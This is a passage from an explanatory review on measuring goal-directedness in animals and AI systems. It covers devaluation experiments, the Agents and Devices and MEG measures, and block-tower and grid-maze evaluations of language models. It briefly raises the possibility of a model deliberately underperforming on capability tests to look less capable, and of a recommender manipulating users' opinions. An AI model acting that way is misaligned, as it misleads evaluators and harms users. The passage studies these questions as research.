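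*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) proposes instead that habits form because animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward becomes predictable. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, the rats were still goal-directed, although rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewards. The tone had led to food only half the time. When every tone brought at least one reward, the rats did form a habit, even though they earned the same total number of rewards as a comparison group that stayed goal-directed.

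Both accounts may be partly right, but neither supports a simple rule that goal-directed actions come first and habits replace them. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats on an interval schedule that responded to devaluation of the reward after 16 sessions but not after two or eight. Bouton also reviews evidence that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make an animal goal-directed again, which suggests that the habit suppressed its knowledge of the outcome without erasing it.

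The same rat can be goal-directed with one lever and habitual with another, or switch when someone moves it to a different box. A ranking of animals that gave rats a single score for goal-directedness would have to average over situations that an experimenter chose.

### Crows, jays and tomorrow's breakfast

In the lever experiments, rats had already performed the action and seen what it produced. A more demanding test is whether an animal can work out the effect of an action it has never tried. Godfrey-Smith describes an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. An animal that learns only associations will expect fruit when it next feels the wind. An animal that learns from reward might shake the branch by accident, get fruit, and then shake it again. An animal that understands the cause could shake the branch on purpose, even if it had never done so before.

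In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues built a version of this test for New Caledonian crows, which are known for making tools. The birds learned about a puzzle box that sometimes gave them food, and from what they saw they should have been able to work out a new way to operate it. Two-year-old children did so, but the crows didn't, although they readily repeated actions that had brought them food. So sophisticated tool use doesn't guarantee this kind of causal reasoning, though failing on one puzzle box doesn't prove that crows lack it.

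The best-known experiment on planning used western scrub jays, which hide food and recover it later. Raby and colleagues (2007) had each bird alternate between waking up in a compartment where it got breakfast and waking up in one where it didn't. In the evenings, the birds could eat only powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide. Then one evening the experimenters provided whole nuts and places to hide them in both compartments. The jays hid about three times as many in the compartment where they had gone hungry.

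The birds had never had a chance to hide food there and benefit from it, so reward alone can't explain what they did. But they may have associated the compartment with hunger, and jays may tend to hide food wherever they have felt hungry, without thinking about the next morning.

Raby and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids this explanation. The jays got breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When they could hide both foods in the evening, they put more of each in the compartment where they didn't usually get it. Critics can still suggest that jays inherit a tendency to spread each type of food around, and so avoid hiding peanuts in a place they associate with peanuts.

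The second experiment makes planning more plausible, because planning explains both results while a critic needs a different explanation for each. It would help to test what happens if a jay learns at the last minute that the compartment where it had gone hungry will have breakfast from now on. A planner should stop favouring that compartment at once, but a bird that responds to old associations should take longer.

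Dung uses scrub jays as his example of an animal that can plan. His minimum requirement for agency is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which he expects all mammals and many other animals to meet. If the jays' caching turned out to be instinctive, they would probably still meet this requirement, but the caching would no longer be evidence that they plan a night ahead.

Recent work on chimpanzees concerns how they respond to reasons more than how they plan. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees chose between two containers after a clue about which one held food. They then received a clue that favoured the other container and chose again. They changed their minds more often when the second clue was stronger than the first. They also took account of information that undermined an earlier clue, such as learning that a rattling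 sound had come from a stone.

This bears on Dung's most demanding dimension, acting for reasons. Dung counts a state as a belief only if the animal can combine it with different desires and correct it in response to new evidence. The chimpanzees clearly corrected something like a belief. It is harder to judge whether they also reflected on their reasons, but discounting a clue because its source was misleading is closer to such reflection than anything the rats did.

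### Is staying alive enough?

Researchers fall into two camps over the bacterium and the rat. Barandiaran and colleagues, and other "enactivists", hold that a living thing has goals because it has to keep itself going and can fail. Others hold that only systems that represent an outcome and act because of it have goals. Tomasello seems closer to the second camp, since Penguin's summary describes psychological agents as monitoring whether their behaviour is working.

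The two camps look for different evidence. The first needs evidence that an organism builds and repairs itself and regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it survive. Adler's mutants, which swim toward a sugar they can't digest, needn't count against this view. They are making a mistake by the standard of their own survival, and only something with a standard can make a mistake. An organism whose movements had no connection to its survival would be a stronger challenge.

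The second camp would want the animal to change its behavior when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing the outcome, before the animal has had time to learn by trial and error. It would also accept brain evidence that the animal represents the outcome and uses that representation to guide its behavior. There is no such evidence for *E. coli*'s response to galactose, and the cricket test has not yet produced any for wasps.

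| System | Keeps itself alive by its own activity | Acts on what an outcome is worth now |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* climbing a gradient | Yes | Mostly no |
| Rat pressing a lever from habit | Yes | No, for this action |
| Rat pressing for a food it wants | Yes | Yes |
| Navigation software | No | Yes, within its domain |

Navigation software can compare outcomes without having anything at stake, and the reverse is true of *E. coli*, so neither property is just a stronger form of the other. Dung nevertheless puts bacteria at the low end and goal-directed rats at the high end of one dimension. That works for living things, since they all meet the lower standard, but it hides whether a system has anything at stake, which is what the first camp cares about.

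The second standard is more useful for comparing animals, because it can give different results for different animals and actions. Dung similarly concedes that goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, from his own list, tell us little about how animals differ, since every animal has at least a minimal amount of each. He does find some differences in degree, and counts cats and other mammals as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives and don't behave in stereotyped ways. He also says nobody knows how widespread goal-directed control is among animals.

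These experiments fit Ngo's guess that most animals have several of his traits to various degrees, but the evidence is stronger for some traits than for others. There is good evidence that rats choose some actions based on their consequences and that wasps are more flexible than their reputation suggests. The evidence on planning comes from far fewer species, and it gets weaker the further ahead the animal would have to plan.

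## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

A devaluation experiment can show that a rat presses a lever to get the food, but it doesn't yield a number for comparing the rat with another animal or a computer program. Computer scientists have tried to fill this gap with formal methods that derive a probability, a diagram or a score from a system's behaviour.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A "device" explanation is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system pursues it reasonably well. The device explanation is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the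 shape of the path unexplained. The agent explanation is better for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well just by reacting to the board, but a full description of its reactions would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent explanations, averaged over all the goals considered, give to the observed actions, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device explanations. Bayes' rule then gives

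$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. There were four possible goals, one for each balloon. Each device was a table that set the next move based on the last move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ under the agent explanations and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ under the device explanations, so the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle moved in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.

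The method allows for some incompetence, an allowance Ngo had found missing from older accounts. On one run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36. The method still classified the triangle as an agent, at odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device would hardly ever have got there.

The answer also depends on which explanations the observer allows. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation was far better. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation was much better for the same moves. The calculation gave a randomly moving triangle a 92% probability of being a device, but only because it has no option for "neither".

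Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability. Kenton and colleagues raise two further problems. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of the choice. And because the method considers only what a system actually did, it may mistake a lucky object, such as the rock that blocks a pipe, for an agent.

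### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues' own test avoids both problems by changing the consequences of a system's actions and checking whether its policy changes too. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

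$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30.

Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. If both change at once, it should still go right. A mouse that just likes going right would go right in all three cases.

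The test can also show whether an agent values something for itself or only as a means to something else. The experimenter can hand out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also disconnect the mouse's choice from everything it normally affects. An agent would then have no reason to adapt, so any remaining response must have another cause.

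A researcher who repeats these experiments for every variable can draw a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals behind them. Kenton and colleagues proved that the diagram will be correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way. The experimenter must also be able to change how any variable depends on the others and let the agents learn about the change. A computer simulation can come close to this, but nobody could do it to a company operating in a real market.

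The test can be useful even as a thought experiment. Some researchers had suggested stopping a content recommender from manipulating its users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such models from data about past users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the model and, in turn, the recommender's policy. By this test, a recommender that adapts to how people can be influenced is influencing them in a goal-directed way.

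However, if the diagram of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. The procedure also fails when two agents want the same thing. If a human and a robot both try to satisfy the human's preferences, it wrongly finds only one agent.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

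To make predictions from a goal, MacDermott and colleagues had to decide how an agent with that goal would behave if it were less than perfect. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They then keep whichever of these model policies predicts the real system best. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the score is

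$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ stands for each decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ for the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ for the number of options. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

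In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The model policies go toward the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ represents how reliably the model mouse does what is best for it. The best match is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

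$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. A mouse that goes either way at random scores zero. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change these scores.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it would not fail so reliably by chance. Oddly, the thermostat whose boiler an engineer has replaced with a cooler should therefore score as high as one that works. It keeps cooling the room as the temperature drops, which is the worst possible choice for keeping the room warm. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

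The maximum score increases with the number of decisions and options. If the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time makes ten such choices instead of one, its score rises to 1.93, compared with 0.69 for a perfect mouse that makes only one. MEG is best understood as an amount of evidence, and comparing systems makes sense only if they face the same task.

When the goal is unknown, a researcher can calculate the score for many utility functions and keep the highest. For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues represented the utility function with a neural network and adjusted the network until its predictions stopped improving. This search can miss the best utility function, so it may underestimate the score.

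### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square upwards. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, goal-directedness scores fell as a good policy was made less competent, as they should. The policy acted at random some of the time. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the best-fitting goal that the search could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

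The tenfold gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more surprising, since a policy that acts well 90% of the time seems to be pursuing the reward. The gap probably arises because MEG's model policies avoid mistakes that lose a lot of reward more than those that lose little, whereas these policies were as likely to step off the cliff at random as to take a harmless detour. If so, a system that usually pursues a goal can still get a low score for it because of the kind of mistakes it makes.

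In another experiment the policies were optimal, but MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward roughly halved, though it rose slightly at the end. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its moves better than the real one did. The search can also fall short. In the top row, a network that can represent the actual reward should have found a goal that scores at least 37.8, but it reached only 34.3 on average.

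### Means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem about intermediate steps toward a goal. For example, if a student's choices affect whether she gets a job only through her exam result, her MEG score for the exam result must be at least as high as her score for the job.

The proof converts any goal about the job into a goal about the exam. If the job is worth 10, and she gets it with probability 0.6 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail, then a pass is worth 6 and a fail 1. Every way of studying has the same expected utility under both goals, so the exam goal predicts her behaviour just as well as the job goal, and some other goal about the exam may predict it better. MacDermott and colleagues call the exam result a pseudo-terminal goal because she behaves as if she wanted it for its own sake.

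This bears on Ngo's trait of scale. If a system can affect next year only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as strongly directed at tomorrow as at next year. A low score for tomorrow would therefore rule out any strong long-term goal, but a high score would not establish one, since the system might be directed at nothing beyond tomorrow.

### The limits its inventors describe

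MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If a researcher measures goal-directedness toward a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it pursues a goal involving something the researcher didn't measure, so they don't treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goals.

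The score also covers only the situations that a system gets into. Two policies that differ only in their first move might spend the rest of their time in different parts of a maze and score very differently. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, the door-seeking agent and the red-seeking one would get the same scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, might separate a system's real goals from those that only fit its behaviour so far.

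The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment to see how they would do, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough. CliffWorld was small enough for a personal laptop, but the calculation may be infeasible for a system with a great many options.

### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object to any attempt to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. They begin with cases meant as counterexamples to the definition behind MEG. In the simplest, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. They argue that because no route leads to cheese, all routes are equally good, so wandering at random counts as the best possible pursuit of cheese. By the same reasoning, anything would be goal-directed toward everything it cannot influence.

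MEG doesn't have this consequence. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random. Knowing the goal then predicts behaviour no better than chance, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any utility that a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but a score of zero means that none of them is goal-directed toward it.

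Replacing the mouse with a stone makes no difference. A stone has only one option, so there is no choice to predict, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may apply to stones.

They are less sure about a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. Its score is also zero, because every policy still has the same expected utility and the proof needs only that. But the theorem as stated might not apply, since someone could say that the mouse affects what happens by choosing its route in.

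MEG cannot detect a desire that a system has no opportunity to act on. For example, a hungry mouse in a cage without cheese gets the same score as a mouse that dislikes cheese. Researchers can reduce this problem by first estimating the system's abilities, as some tests of language models do.

### Which goal, and how many agents?

Granularity, the problem behind the tennis example, is a more serious objection. If every trial so far has used cheddar, the goals "get cheese" and "get cheddar" receive the same MEG score until an experimenter puts gouda on the other side.

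A researcher can't settle the matter by choosing the description with the highest score. When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score among all the candidate goals, so adding more finely specified goals can raise it but never lower it. Orseau and colleagues' method partly addresses this because it can give less weight to goals that take longer to describe. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so the observer must also choose a language.

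*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out a related difficulty with combining goals. A rat might have the goal of reaching a big yellow cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big yellow cheese and a small pink one in another. Blending the behaviours that suit these two goals is different from planning the best route to all three cheeses. So even a researcher who has measured each goal correctly can't predict how a rat with both goals will behave by adding the results together.

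Rajcic and Søgaard's other strong objection concerns agents that respond to one another. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may have anticipated this. If each mouse makes ten moves to the left or right, there are more than a million combinations, even before either mouse reacts to the other's moves.

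MEG can be used with the second mouse if that mouse's policy is fixed, because it then counts as part of the environment. How to apply MEG is much less clear if the second mouse learns. The calculation compares the first mouse's policy with others it might have followed, and the second mouse would have learned to behave differently in response to each. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents but assume that they all respond optimally to one another, which real mice, people and companies often fail to do. This limits what anyone can measure today, since many AI systems will work alongside people and other AI systems.

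### Does this make goal-directedness subjective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Their objections support a weaker conclusion, that behaviour can't provide a single number for how goal-directed a mouse is in general. Once researchers agree on the variables, the situations and the candidate goals, the answer is a matter of fact, as a car's speed is once the frame of reference is fixed. They will all calculate 0.19 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools when researchers state their assumptions openly, so the disagreement is more about whether to call the measures "objective" than about how to use them.

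They also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They attribute this to networks having too many different ways to achieve the same goal. However, these networks only sorted points into categories, so by Butlin's criterion they had no goals. Other researchers usually train probes on a network's activity rather than its weights, and often within a single network, where the same number plays the same role each time.

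Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place AI systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. This could well expose dangerous behaviour, but it still faces the problem of granularity, because an observer can't say that a system persists without saying what it persists in doing.

### What behaviour leaves open

One practical reason to infer a system's goals is to predict what it will do in untested conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far this is possible under generous assumptions: the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, the AI always takes the best action according to its own model of the world, and that model is correct about the effects of its actions in training.

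In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. In training, A helps two types and B helps three, so the AI prefers B. Only two of the types have good blood pressure. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who are also taking a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

Nobody can predict which treatment the AI will choose. Three of the five types never had good blood pressure in training, so the data do not show how they will respond to treatment once they have it. The AI might believe that B will now help four of the types and A only one, or equally that A will help four and B two. Both beliefs match everything that happened in training, and an AI would have behaved the same way with either.

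Behaviour does narrow the possibilities somewhat. Without any data, the advantage that the AI sees in B over A could be anywhere between −1 and 1. Here it must be between −0.4 and 0.8. An observer can be certain that the AI will still prefer B only if

$$P_B(\text{helped}, z) > P_A(\text{helped}, z) + 1 - P(z)$$

where $P(z)$ is the share of patients in training who already had good blood pressure, and the other terms are the shares who had it and were helped by each treatment. The formula allows for the worst case, in which B helps none of the remaining patients and A helps all of them. In the example this would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had good blood pressure, and that B had helped 80% of them and A 20%. Then 0.72 is greater than 0.18 + 0.1, and the observer can rule out A.

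Bellot and colleagues also show that the limits get tighter if an observer has watched the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns that conditions have changed in some unspecified way, the observer can't rule out any choice, however long they have watched.

An observer can infer less when the AI's goal is uncertain, as it usually is for anyone trying to discover goals. An AI might be maximising a different definition of a healthy patient from the one its developers intended. If the developers can assume nothing about how the two definitions are related, they can't infer anything from its behaviour about what it will do in the new conditions. If the AI's definition agrees with theirs for at least 90% of the patients they count as healthy, the range for the advantage of B widens only a little, to between −0.64 and 0.82. Developers therefore need some independent reason to think the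 AI's goal is close to the intended one, though they don't need to know it exactly.

Some beliefs are almost impossible to infer from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues asked whether an observer could tell if an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing this, so behaviour alone can never prove that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair. It also can't show that the AI thinks they are even roughly fair. An alternative is to decode a system's beliefs from its internal states and judge its choices against those beliefs, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does.

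### Measures of control

Several measures proposed in 2026 concern how much a system can influence what happens to it, not what it is trying to achieve. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that should lead to observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. They measure its agency by its empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that its choice of action could carry about its next observation:

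$$\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; O_{t+1})$$

They calculated empowerment for an agent in a simple maze. The agent can go left or right, with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, or first visit a cue that reveals which is which. Once it has gone left or right, it can't leave. At the start, left and right look the same to the agent because each offers an even chance of cheese or a shock. It effectively has two options, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If it goes left or right straight away, its empowerment drops to zero.

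Wilson and colleagues describe these results as intermediate, high and low agency. But they all come from the same agent at different places in the maze, and the agent that is stuck with the cheese has reached its goal. The calculation also takes its probabilities from the agent's own model of the maze, so it doesn't measure behaviour alone. Wilson and colleagues note that if they counted only the actions an agent would actually choose, one that strongly prefers cheese would always have zero empowerment, because its preference leaves it with a single choice at every step. A stronger goal could then mean a lower score. Empowerment is closer to what Dung calls efficacy than to goal-directedness.

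*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also uses empowerment, but counts only sequences of actions that the system can carry out. It includes control cases to catch false positives. In one, the system looks busy but has only one possible action. In another, the system follows an outside timetable that a researcher might mistake for the system's own choices.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes "bi-predictability", which compares the information that a system's state $S$ and action $A$ share with the next state $S'$ against the total uncertainty in all three:

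$$P = \frac{MI(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

The score can't exceed ½. If someone sets a lamp's switch to on or off at random, regardless of the lamp's current state, then the current state, the setting and the next state each carry one bit of uncertainty. The setting fully determines the next state, so the score is 1/3. The score would be the same whether the person wanted light or was just playing with the switch.

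Influence may work better as a minimum requirement than as a measure. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose such a requirement in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) studies how a system and its surroundings disturb each other, with the boundary between them chosen by the observer. To check that a system affects what it observes, *From Prediction to Self* (2026) forces the system's action to zero and looks for a spike. A system that fails such a check will also score zero on MEG for any goal that concerns the effects being checked, but a system can pass without having goals, like the lamp.

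## Do AI systems plan by the consequences of their actions?

An AI system can be able to plan without doing so, just as a chess player who can calculate ten moves ahead may still move a piece on impulse. It therefore helps to ask four separate questions. Can the system work out where a sequence of actions would lead? Does it use that ability for the goal someone has given it? Does it choose actions because of their outcomes, or for some other reason that happens to favour the same actions? How far ahead are the outcomes that influence it?

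One success or failure rarely shows whether an AI system plans by the consequences of its actions. A language model that books a sensible train connection may have compared arrival times or copied the pattern of many similar bookings. If it books a bad one, it may be unable to read timetables, or it may have stopped looking after the first result.

### Ability and effort

MEG scores depend partly on competence, so a mouse with poor eyesight will score low however hard it looks for the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this effect. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they compare what a system achieves with the best that its own abilities would allow:

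$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ measures success at the task, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies available to a system with that level of ability. A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and that picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. One model measures the blocks well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. Another model measures so badly that it could average at most 16 cm, but it reaches that height, so it scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

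Everitt and colleagues used a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. With blocks of 9.5 and 10 cm, a model that measures each one once will get them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If it averages 25 readings of each, it will do so less than 4% of the time. There were four tasks:

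- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, say how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- *Plan and execute*: work out the same split and build it, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

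To measure each model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of these tasks separately, such as estimating the height of a single block or building a given arrangement. They then simulated a model that made the same errors on each part but always acted on its estimates. In the information-gathering task, the simulation added errors from the model's own height estimates to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average over 10,000 simulated runs became the standard for that model.

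In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results could not rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it measured each block only once and built a poor tower.

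The scores could be higher or lower than performance alone would suggest. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well within the full task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task.

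The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Two other tests gave similar orders. One recorded whether the models tried again when a tower they were building kept falling down, and the other counted how many times they measured a single block. Everitt and colleagues warn that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which a simple count can't distinguish from persistence.

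The reason the models stopped early is less clear. Longer conversations did not explain it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not enough to close the gap. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 25 times. If so, a model that stops after one reading may be pursuing another goal very well. The score measures only how far a model uses its abilities for the goal in the prompt, not what else the model might be pursuing.

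The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tests. If it holds back equally on the parts and the whole, it gets a score of 1. This might happen through low effort or a deliberate attempt to look less capable. The eight models tested are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those kept making up the blocks world's responses. The results are better evidence that a model can fail to use its full ability than that current systems do.

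### A key with no door

Even a system that makes full use of an ability may be following a fixed routine rather than choosing actions by their outcomes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by changing which actions lead to the goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time.

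The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more inner walls. About 97% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. On grids without inner walls it made no mistakes, but in the densest mazes only 67% of its moves were optimal.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, none of which changed its difficulty. A model that simply tended to move right, like the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example, would have done much worse on some of these versions. The team compared 300 pairs of grids for each change and found no significant difference in how often the model succeeded or chose the best move.

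In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. This is a simple case of planning, because the key is useful only for reaching the goal.

The more revealing test had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those took it toward the key.

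When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, chance alone could easily produce that gap.

A key that opens nothing resembles a food that a rat no longer wants, because in both cases something has lost its value and the experimenter checks whether the subject still goes after it. On this comparison, the model was acting on outcomes when it ignored the key, and its detours look like a habit. But the comparison fails in at least three ways:

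- Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome and leaves the effect of its action alone. Removing the door does the reverse, since the model's goal stays the same and the key stops helping. It is closer to giving Manusky and colleagues' mice their drink whether or not they pressed.
- A rat in the test gets no food from the lever and has to rely on what it remembers. The model could see the whole grid on every move, including the fact that there was no door.
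- A rat's habit comes from its own rewarded presses. Arghal and colleagues did not train the model to fetch keys. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

The last difference matters for predicting what language models will do. A rat can form habits only from things it has done, but a model may act on associations from anything people have written about.

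It would also help to know how often the model crosses the same square when it is empty, since collecting a key on a shortest route takes no extra steps. To copy the animal experiments more closely, researchers could train a model to fetch red gems by one route and blue gems by another, then tell it that red gems are now worthless. If the model chose by outcomes, it would abandon the red route on its next attempt. A second model, told instead that blue gems are worthless, would serve as the control.

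All these grids were fully visible. When Arghal and colleagues hid each square until the model came near it, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its path and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned mostly about their current position and seldom about where they had been.

### Reading a map and a plan inside the model

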